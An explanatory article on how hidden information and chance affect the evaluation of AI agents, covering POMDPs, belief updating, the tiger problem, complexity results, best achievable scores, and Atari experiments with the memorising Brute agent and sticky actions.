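# Partial observability and non-determinism in the evaluation of AI agents

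## Hidden information and chance in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, repeatedly receiving information about its surroundings and choosing an action. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks in a game, a simulator, a copy of a website or a physical room, and counting how often they succeed. Two properties of a task affect how to interpret that count. The first is partial observability, which means that the agent sees only part of what matters to the outcome. The second is non-determinism, which is any variation between runs of the same task, so a sequence of actions that works in one run may fail in another.

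Most work outside the laboratory involves both hidden information and chance. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the example of booking a holiday, where the agent does not know whether an airline will cancel the flight, and two agents may try to take the same hotel room at the same moment. Many tests involve little or none of either, and critics conclude that high scores on them make agents look more capable than they are.

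### One robot, four versions of a task

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key on an open grid of squares. The state is everything that affects what happens next: where the robot stands, where the key lies, and whether the robot holds it. The observation is what the robot's sensors show at one step. The robot picks an action, the action changes the state, and the new state produces a new observation. This repeats until the robot has the key or the episode (one attempt at the task) reaches its limit. The limit is eight moves and a single attempt to pick something up. The key lies three squares east and two squares north of the start.

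In the easiest version, the robot sees the whole map and its wheels always work, so someone can write the solution in advance: east three times, north twice, pick up. A robot that follows this list succeeds every time, even with its camera off.

If the wheels slip on one move in ten, leaving the robot where it was, the list works only when all five moves succeed, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A robot that checks its position after each move and repeats the failures needs at least five successful moves out of eight, which happens 99.5% of the time.

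In another version of the task, the robot's wheels work reliably but the map is hidden. The robot knows which square it is on but sees nothing beyond it, and the key is equally likely to be in its old place or in the mirror-image place to the west. Eight moves are too few to visit both, so a guess succeeds half the time. If the robot knows that a signpost one square south of the start shows which side the key is on, it can go there first. This takes it away from both places, but the whole trip still needs only seven moves, and the robot succeeds every time.

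When the map is hidden and the wheels slip, the list of moves succeeds 30% of the time. Going by the signpost leaves room for one slip, and even a perfect decision-maker succeeds only about 82% of the time.

| Map | Wheels | Fixed list of moves | Best achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Reliable | 100% | 100% |
| Seen | Slipping | 59% | 99.5% |
| Hidden | Reliable | 50% | 100% |
| Hidden | Slipping | 30% | 82% |

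The best achievable score is the score an ideal agent would get under the same limits on information and control. The ideal robot and the robot with its camera off get the same score in the top row, so that version of the test does not distinguish between them.

Existing software for experiments of this kind lets researchers change one property of a task and leave the rest alone. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used library of grid worlds in which actions have fixed results by default and the agent can see either the whole grid or only a limited distance. In one task, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a green square while seeing only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. An add-on from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, shows the agent the full grid instead. For the related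 three-dimensional library, Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* documents an add-on that by default passes on the agent's chosen action with probability 0.9 and otherwise substitutes a random one.

### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of acting with hidden state and chance is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence, and define it by six parts:

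- S, the set of states.
- A, the set of actions.
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the slipping wheels, T gives 0.9 to the next square and 0.1 to the present one.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, for instance 1 for picking up the key and 0 for anything else.
- Ω, the set of possible observations.
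- O, the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Both properties of the grid example are conditions on these functions. An environment is deterministic if, for every state and action, T assigns probability 1 to a single next state, and stochastic otherwise. It is fully observable if each observation reveals the whole relevant state, in which case the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Partial observability also includes distorted observations. Kaelbling and colleagues use the motivating example of a robot that has a map of its office building but whose sensors sometimes register a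 T-junction as an L-junction. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It therefore needs memory, which it can summarize as a belief, meaning the probabilities it should assign to the possible states given its past observations and actions.

The distinction between hidden information and chance is less firm than it looks in the notation. *Agent Design Space* points out that one can model a stochastic system as a deterministic system whose results depend on features the agent does not observe. For example, if a robot's wheel slips on a patch of oil that the robot cannot see, the slip appears random to the robot, though an observer who saw the oil could predict it.

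A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. The list of moves in the grid is an open-loop policy: it fixes the whole sequence at the start and ignores every later observation. A closed-loop policy makes its actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. Atanasov, in *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of robotics lectures, notes that open-loop control is a special case of closed-loop control and so never does better, and that the two perform equally well when movement has no noise. (That equality presumes a known starting state. With the key hidden, the robot that reads the signpost beats every fixed list even on perfect wheels.)

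Atanasov's example of a two-game chess match, with sudden death after a tie, shows how much feedback can help. Suppose bold play wins half its games and loses the rest, while timid play always draws. The best plan fixed in advance (an open-loop policy) wins the match 50% of the time. Playing timidly only when ahead (a closed-loop policy) wins it 62.5% of the time, even though the player is no better at any single game. However, there are many more closed-loop policies to search. With ten states, ten actions and four steps, Atanasov counts 10⁴ open-loop policies and 10³¹ closed-loop ones.

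### Where variation between runs comes from

A stochastic environment is only one source of non-determinism. Wheels slip, a web page changes overnight, a call to an external tool times out.

Other people, and the simulated users that stand in for them, are another source of hidden information and chance. In many tests of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer, who may give the order number in the first message on one run and withhold it on the next. Formally, this customer is part of the environment. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) models tool-using agents as acting in a POMDP whose state includes the database's contents and the user's preferences. The agent learns about both only through the user's messages and the output of its tools. Users still deserve separate treatment because they react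 to wording. If the agent phrases a question slightly differently, it may get a different answer, which changes the rest of the conversation.

The agent itself is another source of chance, because a language model draws each word or fragment of a word from a probability distribution. Two runs from an identical starting point may therefore call different tools or contradict each other. Engineers can make the model always choose the most likely continuation, but Abichandani and colleagues observe that floating-point arithmetic and differences between machines can still change the output, even with the same model and the same history.

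The source of variation in an agent's results matters to an evaluator. Variation in the environment or the user is part of the task, and a good closed-loop policy can respond to it. Variation from sampling comes from the agent, so it occurs even in a fully observable, deterministic grid. Fixing the seed, the number that determines a simulator's random draws, makes the environment repeatable but may leave the agent as variable as before. A common measure of repeatability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task has a pass^8 of 43% on that task. Pass^k combines the effects of all these sources of variation unless the evaluator holds all but one fixed.

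### Where familiar tests fall

The classic planning test is blocks-world, in which the agent must restack a set of blocks into a given arrangement. The agent is shown the full arrangement at the start, and every legal move has its intended effect. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes PlanBench, a collection of such problems for language models, as fully observable and deterministic. Atari video games, long a standard test for agents that learn by trial and error, are similar. A single screen shows nearly everything, though not which way a ball is travelling, and in the original emulator the same joystick inputs from the same start always produce the same game.

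Most tests of language-model agents involve hidden information or chance. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which such agents are trained and tested, treats the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as the general case. The survey classes WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing, as partially observable because the agent sees only the open tab or part of a page. It classes WebVoyager, which sends agents to live websites, as nondeterministic because pages update and pop-ups appear without warning. Some text games are random by design. Aghzal and colleagues mention one in which the command to go down works 75% of the time.

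| Test | What the agent sees | Same action, same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world in PlanBench | The whole state | Yes |
| Atari, original emulator | Nearly the whole state | Yes |
| Frozen Lake, a grid game with slippery ice | The whole state | No |
| WebArena | One tab or part of a page | Mostly |
| WebVoyager | Part of a live website | No |
| τ²-bench, customer service | Messages and tool output | No |

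Classifications differ on borderline cases such as web navigation. Aghzal and colleagues list it as deterministic, which is reasonable for a private copy of a site that the evaluator can reset, but much less so for the live web.

Other tests remove the feedback loop altogether. According to Li and colleagues, Mind2Web shows an agent stored snapshots of real websites and compares its next action with the one a person took, so a wrong click has no consequences. TaskBench requires a complete plan of tool calls but never runs it. A closed-loop policy has no advantage in either test because it receives no feedback.

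The complaint that tests show everything and leave nothing to chance applies well to blocks-world but poorly to many current language-model benchmarks. The labels are little guide, though, to how much hidden information or chance affects the agent. For example, a web task may hide nearly all of a site, but this doesn't make the task harder if the first page the agent opens contains everything it needs.

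### Three meanings of "overstates"

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) argue that many evaluations assume stable rules, reliable tools and a single explicit goal, "often overestimating real-world readiness". Aghzal and colleagues had argued earlier that small, controlled environments leave out noise and uncertainty, so a strong planning result there does not guarantee one in a realistic setting. Both statements combine three claims that need different evidence.

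One claim is that the scores are too high. Supporting it requires running the same agent on both the test and the real work, or at least on a version of the test with a perturbation (a deliberate change such as sensor noise, a failed tool call or a moved object). A lower score on the harder version is not enough, because the best possible score may also have fallen. In the grid, hiding the map and loosening the wheels lowers the ideal robot's score from 100% to 82%, so an agent that falls from 100% to 80% is only 2 points below the best possible score. Test scores can also be too low. An office worker who lacks a detail can usually ask a colleague, so a test that forbids asking hides more information than the job does.

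A different claim is that tests rank agents wrongly, which matters most to someone choosing between two products. Scores could be twenty points too high for every agent and the order would still be right. Suppose a second robot checks its position after every move but fumbles the pick-up one time in twenty. On the seen map with reliable wheels, it scores 95% and loses to the fixed list. Once the wheels slip, it still scores about 95%, while the list scores 59%. Showing such a reversal requires running several agents on both versions of the test, with enough episodes to rule out luck. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also make this claim, because the leading model in their grid game changed with the size of the grid.

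Finally, a test may reward a different skill from the one the work needs. The score can accurately measure how well a robot finds a route on a known map, while the job requires it to notice when it has slipped or decide whether a signpost is worth a detour. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gain information. For example, stopping to ask the way takes time, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns where it is. When the agent already sees the whole state, it has no need to gather information, so the test gives no credit for doing that well.

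Score gaps alone are not enough to establish whether this claim is true. A researcher can also remove the observations and see whether the score falls, look at what agents do before they commit to an action, or check whether success on one version predicts success on the other. The claim may be true even where the test ranks agents correctly, if the strongest agents happen to be good at both skills. The ranking would stop being correct once a developer trained an agent for the test alone.

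## What theory says about hidden information and chance

Hidden information lowers a fully trained agent's score only when something about the task varies from one episode to the next. In the easiest version of the grid task, the robot with its camera off did as well as the ideal robot, but not because the map was visible. If the key always lay in the same place and the wheels never slipped, a robot that had practised the task could fetch the key every time with its camera off and the map hidden.

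### When a fixed list of actions is enough

Suppose that every episode starts in the same state, that the environment is deterministic, and that the sensors are exact. Take any closed-loop policy, however sophisticated, and follow it through an episode:

1. The starting state is always the same, so the first observation is the same, and the policy picks the same first action.
2. That action always leads to the same next state, which produces the same second observation and so the same second action.
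3. This holds at every later step, so the policy plays one sequence of actions in every episode.
4. An open-loop policy that plays back this sequence passes through the same states and earns the same rewards.

The argument needs only a small change if the observations are partly random or the policy makes random choices. The policy may then play different action sequences in different episodes, but the start is fixed and every action has a fixed result, so the expected reward depends only on which sequence it plays. The policy's average score is therefore a weighted average of the scores of fixed sequences. That average can't exceed the highest of those scores, so at least one fixed sequence does as well as the policy. Since this is true of the best closed-loop policy, some open-loop policy is optimal.

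In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) state the result for teams, where each agent needs to know only which agent it is and how many steps have passed. They infer that partial observability matters only when the environment is random enough to require closed-loop policies, and they use this reasoning to criticise a popular StarCraft benchmark.

The result guarantees that a good sequence exists, but the agent still has to find it. Suppose a lock opens after the right 20 presses on a ten-digit keypad and gives no sign of progress before the last one. The same sequence opens it every time, but a learner might have to try 10²⁰ sequences to find it. Even noisy observations make the search much easier. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) gives an efficient method for problems with a fixed starting state, deterministic transitions and noisy sensors.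 Repeating a sequence always leads to the same state, so the learner can collect many noisy readings of that state and compare them with readings from another sequence. If the two sets of readings match, both sequences lead to the same state, and the learner needs to explore onwards from only one of them. This works as long as different states produce measurably different readings.

### When the agent does not know which instance it faces

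The argument fails when the starting state varies and the agent can't see how. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) studies problems in which actions and observations are deterministic, so the unknown initial state is the only source of uncertainty. One example is Mastermind, in which a player guesses a secret word and learns after each guess how many letters match. A trained player could enter the secret at once if it were the same in every game, but has to use the replies when each game has a new one.

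Chance during an episode is equivalent to this kind of uncertainty about the start. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) shows how to convert any POMDP into one with deterministic transitions. The conversion adds a list of random numbers to the starting state, which the agent never sees. The next number in the list determines the result of each action. For example, the wheels slip if the number is below 0.1. Every policy has the same expected score in both versions, so the best achievable score is the same too.

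A simulator's seed fixes all its random draws in advance. If an evaluator uses the same seed in every episode, a simulated robot's wheels slip at the same points each time, and the robot can learn to repeat the move there without looking. If the seed changes and the robot doesn't know the new one, it faces real chance, even though the software is deterministic.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, extend the point to tasks in which the agent sees the whole state. They study how an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) on a limited set of instances should behave in a new one. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The map always identifies the right enclosure, so the task is fully observable.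 The robot can learn to read the map in every training zoo perfectly, so standard training favours the map. But the map in a new zoo may be drawn differently. If the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge). Let D be the agent's training experience and P(M | D) the probability it should give to each possible environment M after that experience. Each test episode works as if someone drew an environment M from P(M | D) and kept it fixed until the end. The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. They prove that a policy's expected score in this POMDP equals its expected score at test time if the real environment comes from the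 distribution the agent assumed before training.

The best policy in an epistemic POMDP usually needs memory. In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess and trying again until it was right. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same answer for the rest of the episode. An agent that ruled out each answer that had failed did equally well in training and much better on new pictures.

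Suppose that training leaves two plausible labels for a picture, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that always gives the likelier label is wrong for the whole episode one time in five. If it instead switches to the other label after a wrong guess, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. Here it chooses the likelier label two times in three and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

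Ghosh and colleagues also tested the idea on four video games that generate new levels. After training on 200 levels of each game, a method designed for the epistemic POMDP clearly beat a standard one on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the maze game to 50 training levels, the standard agent's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

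Whether a test contains hidden information thus depends partly on what the agent already knows. A new instance doesn't create a problem if one policy is best in every environment the agent considers possible, because the agent then doesn't need to know which one it is in. For example, if the rules of a new blocks-world puzzle are clearly stated, an agent that can plan reliably can work out the solution from what it sees.

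### Updating a belief

An agent that can't see the state needs a belief. Kaelbling and colleagues give the rule for updating it, which is Bayes' theorem applied to the POMDP. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of being in s′ after the action, before taking the observation into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights this by how likely the observation o is if the action a led to s′. Dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The updated belief contains everything in the agent's past that is useful for future decisions, so an agent that stores it can discard the individual observations.

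Their small example is a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent in place. At first the agent assigns a probability of one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then moves east and does not see the goal. A move east from square 2 would probably have reached the goal, so the agent probably did not start there. Its probabilities for its current position are now 0.10 for square 1, 0.45 for square 2 and 0.45 for square 4. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.74, so the agent has largely worked out where it is without seeing any landmark.

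### The tiger problem

The same paper contains the now-standard example of a decision under hidden information. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It scores +10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. The agent can also listen, which scores −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

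If the agent can see the tiger, the problem is trivial. Careful and reckless agents both open the right door and score 10, because neither has to listen or guess.

If the tiger is hidden, an agent that opens a door at once averages a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Listening once raises the probability of choosing correctly to 0.85, but the average reward for then opening a door is still negative: 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, or −7.5 after subtracting the 1-point penalty for listening.

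Now suppose the agent listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other:

- Two reports agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If they disagree, they cancel out, and the belief returns to 50–50.
- When two reports agree, they are right with probability 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.970. Opening the other door then averages 0.9698 × 10 − 0.0302 × 100 = 6.68.
- The agent needs 1 / 0.745 = 1.34 pairs of reports on average, which cost 2.68.
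- The average score is 6.68 − 2.68, or about +4.

The same calculation for other rules gives these results, with no discounting and a game that ends when a door opens:

| Listen until one side leads by | Average number of listens | Opens the right door | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open at once) | 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 1 | 85% | −7.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 97.0% | +4.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 99.5% | +5.2 |
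| 4 | 5.7 | 99.9% | +4.2 |

The best achievable score is therefore about 5.2, which comes from waiting for a lead of three. A lead of two is optimal in the original version, where the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, the game continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less. If listening is only 65% accurate in that version, it is optimal to wait for a lead of five.

Hiding the tiger's location turns a tie between the careful and the reckless agent into a gap of about 50 points. It also changes which actions are worth taking. Whether the tiger is on the left or the right, an agent that knew would open the other door without listening, so listening is useful only when the agent doesn't know. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under uncertainty can take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. Some of the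 most useful behaviour when the state is hidden is therefore a mistake in a test that shows the whole state.

### The cost of small slips

Even a small amount of randomness adds up over a long task. Suppose a route takes 50 steps, and at each step the agent has a 2% chance of slipping and staying where it was. A fixed sequence of moves then has a 36% chance of running without a slip (0.98⁵⁰). Over 500 steps, that chance falls to about 4 in 100,000.

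An agent that sees its position does better than a fixed sequence only if it has the time and the means to recover from a slip. If it can repeat each failed step, it needs 50 / 0.98 ≈ 51 steps on average, one more than if no step failed. It arrives in time 99.9% of the time with a limit of 55 steps, and 91% of the time with a limit of 52. With a limit of exactly 50, it does no better than the fixed sequence. The same is true if a slip is irreversible, for instance if the agent falls off a cliff.

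Some fixed action sequences also work despite slips. If the goal is at the end of a straight corridor, an agent that steps east 55 times will almost always reach it without observing anything, because the extra steps only push it against the end wall. When the start is fixed, randomness is necessary for observations to matter, but it isn't sufficient. An evaluator who adds a 2% slip to a test has to check that open-loop policies do worse.

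### How hard it is to find the best policy

Computational complexity theory studies how much computation is needed to find a good policy. It sorts problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. For planning, the size is roughly the length of a full list of the states, actions, observations and probabilities. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

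*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) established the main results for a single agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues) added the case of two or more agents that share a goal but each see something different. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) addressed whether any plan, with no limit on its length, succeeds with more than a given probability.

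| Planning problem | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed | P-complete | Solvable in time that grows as a power of the size |
| No observations at all, limited number of steps | NP-complete | No fast general method known, and probably none exists |
| Partially observed, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Probably harder still |
| Several agents with separate observations, limited number of steps | NEXP-complete | Provably no method whose time grows only as a power of the size |
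| Partially observed, no limit on steps | Undecidable | No algorithm answers the question in every case |

The limited-step results for partially observed and multi-agent problems assume fewer steps than there are states. Even the result in the first row is less favorable than it looks, because a task with 30 independent yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

Planning with no observations is probably computationally easier than planning with some. An agent that sees nothing only has to choose a fixed sequence of actions, while an agent that sees a little must decide how to respond to everything it might see. But observations never lower the best achievable score, because the agent can ignore them. A problem's complexity is therefore a poor guide to the scores agents will get on it.

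These are also worst-case results, and the worst cases can be very artificial. Bernstein and colleagues proved theirs using a problem in which two agents each learn the position of one square on a huge board and must name a tile to put there. The agents avoid a penalty in every case only if their answers always fit a single valid tiling of the whole board, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving a very hard puzzle. Few practical tasks have this structure. The tiger problem, by contrast, has infinitely many possible beliefs, but the best policy only needs to track how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

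Researchers have since identified large groups of partially observed problems that are much easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) assumes that observations are informative enough that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions about what the agent will see. Near-optimal policies then have fairly short descriptions, and an algorithm can find them in time that grows far more slowly than exponentially.

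Learning an unknown environment follows a similar pattern. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) explains that the number of attempts a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, as with the keypad lock, even when computing power is unlimited. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) notes that this doesn't rule out efficient learning in large classes of useful problems, and mentions practical successes in poker, StarCraft and some robotic tasks. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), theorists now focus on settings where the observations contain enough information to recover a compact description of the hidden state. A web page that shows only part of a customer's record is probably closer to these settings than to the lock, because the agent can open the rest of the record.

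### The best achievable score

As in the grid task, an agent's score may drop partly because the best achievable score drops. Hiding the tiger lowers the best achievable score from 10 to about 5.2. An agent that waits for a lead of two and scores 4.0 loses 6 points compared with the visible version, but only 1.2 of them are due to a flaw in its policy. It may well be more capable than an agent that scores 10 with the tiger in view, since the reckless agent also scores 10 there.

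How much the best achievable score falls depends on what is hidden. Hiding the colour of the key in the grid task has no effect, because the colour is irrelevant. Hiding a fact that the agent can infer from what it sees also leaves the best achievable score unchanged, although a weak agent may fail to infer it. If the agent must guess a coin toss it can't see, every agent is limited to 50%, and scores can't separate good guessers from bad ones. Hidden information is most useful to an evaluator when the agent can obtain it with some effort, as with the signpost in the grid or the sounds behind the doors.

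An evaluator can allow for all this by defining competence relative to the best achievable score. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calls an agent δ-optimal for a set of goals if its probability of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could reach. On the hardest version of the grid task, where the ideal robot succeeds 82% of the time, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time meets this standard with δ of about 0.024. The ratio makes sense for success rates but not for scores that can be negative, as in the tiger problem. For those, an evaluator can report how far the agent's score falls below the best policy's.

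The best achievable score can be hard to find. An evaluator can calculate it for a small problem such as the tiger, but the complexity results imply that no method can do so efficiently for every large problem. The evaluator may have to settle for bounds. The score of the best known agent under the same limits is a lower bound, and the best possible score with the whole state visible is an upper bound. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of episodes, the best known agent on 65%, and an ideal agent that sees the whole state on 90%. The tested agent is then between 5 and 30 percentage points below the best achievable score.

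The upper bound can be far too high. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. It compares three versions of the game: in the first, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit; in the second, it sees a record of all its earlier hits and misses; in the third, it also sees the ships. An agent that sees the ships never needs to miss, which no ordinary player can match. The fair upper bound for an agent with a good memory is performance in the second version, because the record contains everything the agent could have remembered.

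Trained agents can also give misleading estimates of these limits. In several simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that agents with memory that saw only part of the state outscored agents without memory that saw all of it. More information can't lower an ideal agent's score, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. A trained agent that sees the full state may therefore score below the best achievable score for agents that see less, so evaluators can't assume its score is an upper bound.

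## Game-playing agents that score well without looking

Researchers have tested whether an agent can score well on well-known benchmarks by following a fixed sequence of actions. They either build an agent that exploits the benchmark's repeatability or remove an ordinary agent's observations. If such an agent scores well, other agents could have earned their scores the same way, but the result doesn't show that they did.

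### The Brute

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm they designed to exploit the Arcade Learning Environment, the software in which researchers test agents on dozens of Atari games. Almost every game in the original version is deterministic and has a fixed start, so the Brute only has to try sequences of actions and remember the best one.

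It stores its experience as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the screen that followed, so each point in the tree represents a complete history of play. The Brute builds the tree as follows:

1. It starts at the root and follows the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for something better. These random actions become rarer at points it has visited often, which keeps the search close to promising sequences.
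2. It adds any new actions and screens to the tree.
3. When the game ends, it works backwards along the path it took and updates the value of each action.

In a deterministic game, the value of action a after history h is

q(h, a) = r + γ × max_b q(h′, b)

where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the history after the action, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the possible next actions b. Untried actions count as minus infinity. The value is therefore never an overestimate, because it comes from a sequence that the Brute has already played and can play again.

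The Brute uses the screen only to tell one history from another. It does not generalize what it learns about one screen to similar screens, and in a deterministic game the list of past actions would distinguish histories just as well.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two agents that learn closed-loop policies. DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural network that learns from the screen how much future score to expect from each action. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST makes the same kind of estimate from hand-designed features of the screen. Each agent played 50 million frames of five games, and its score was the average of its last 100 episodes. The Brute came first in Asterix and Space Invaders and last in the other three games. In an earlier comparison, which used a different procedure, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

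The three defeats show that a good sequence can be hard to find even when one exists. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road to score, and the Brute averaged 1.1 points while each of the learners averaged 32.

### Sticky actions

To make memorised sequences unreliable, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each frame, the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. If the agent chooses a_t at frame t, the executed action A_t is

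- a_t with probability 1 − ς
- A_{t−1} with probability ς

They recommend a stickiness ς of 0.25.

Suppose the agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it. For the new action to start exactly k frames late, the old one must stick k times in a row and then fail to stick, so

P(delay = k) = ς^k (1 − ς)

With ς = 0.25, the new action starts at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is ς / (1 − ς), or a third of a frame, which is about 6 milliseconds at Atari's 60 frames a second. The paper prints the probability of a k-frame delay as (1 − ς)^k ς, which appears to swap the two factors. With that formula, only 25% of actions would start at once, but according to the accompanying text, 25% start late.

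A delay this short hardly affects an agent that watches the screen and corrects itself, but it can disrupt a memorised sequence that depends on exact timing. A sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running without any delay (0.75²⁰). If a delay changes what appears on the screen, it also puts the Brute in a history it has probably never visited, where it has no data and picks actions at random.

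Machado and colleagues then trained and scored all three agents again with sticky actions. The table gives the average scores without and with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
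| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Randomness hurt the Brute, the memorising agent, much more than it hurt DQN or Sarsa. The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and fell from first place to last both there and in Space Invaders. DQN's score never fell by more than 11%, and Sarsa's fell by at most 19%, in Space Invaders. A drop in the best achievable score can't explain the Brute's result in Asterix, since Sarsa still scored 3,411 there under the same conditions.

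The deterministic games had therefore ranked agents wrongly in two cases out of five, but they had not inflated DQN's scores by much. Machado and colleagues also found little inflation when they extended the test to 60 games and compared the results with earlier published ones. DQN and Sarsa did worse in only three games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

Every agent in this experiment was tested under the same conditions it trained in, so the results don't show how a DQN trained without sticky actions would perform with them. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. It used agents whose neural networks had evolved by trial and error on 61 Atari games. The version that had memorised its games did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. A version trained with some randomness held up better but scored lower when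 the games were deterministic, so choosing between the two by their deterministic scores would have favoured the one that handled randomness worse.

### Other ways to add chance

Researchers had already tried several other remedies for determinism in Atari games.

| Method | What varies | Can memorised sequences still work? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | The agent does nothing for 0 to k steps at the start | Yes | Has no effect in some games |
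| Human starts | The episode begins at a random point taken from a person's game | Yes | Scores depend on the starting point |
| Random action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | Rarely | A single wrong move can be fatal |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | Rarely | The agent can't react until the action ends |
| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes continues | Rarely | The agent loses a little control |

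Random no-ops and human starts change only the first state, so everything after it remains deterministic. With up to 30 no-ops, for example, there are at most 31 different starts, and a memoriser can learn a sequence of actions for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with either kind of start. Human starts also make scores hard to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't earn the 21 points available in a full game.

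The other three methods add chance throughout the episode, and the game Q*bert shows how they differ. The player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Random action noise can push a careful player off. So can a fixed delay, because the old action continues until the delay is over, even if the player has chosen a new one. With sticky actions, a player approaching the edge can choose to do nothing a few frames early, and the old action will almost certainly have stopped in time. Random frame skips don't change the chosen action, but each action takes effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time.

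Go-Explore, an algorithm that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs announced in 2018, raised the question of when randomness has to be present. The algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game, and repeatedly restores the emulator to one of them to explore from there. This exploits repeatability as thoroughly as the Brute does. The first results, on the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge, came from tests with random no-ops, and critics objected that memorised sequences of actions could still succeed in these tests.

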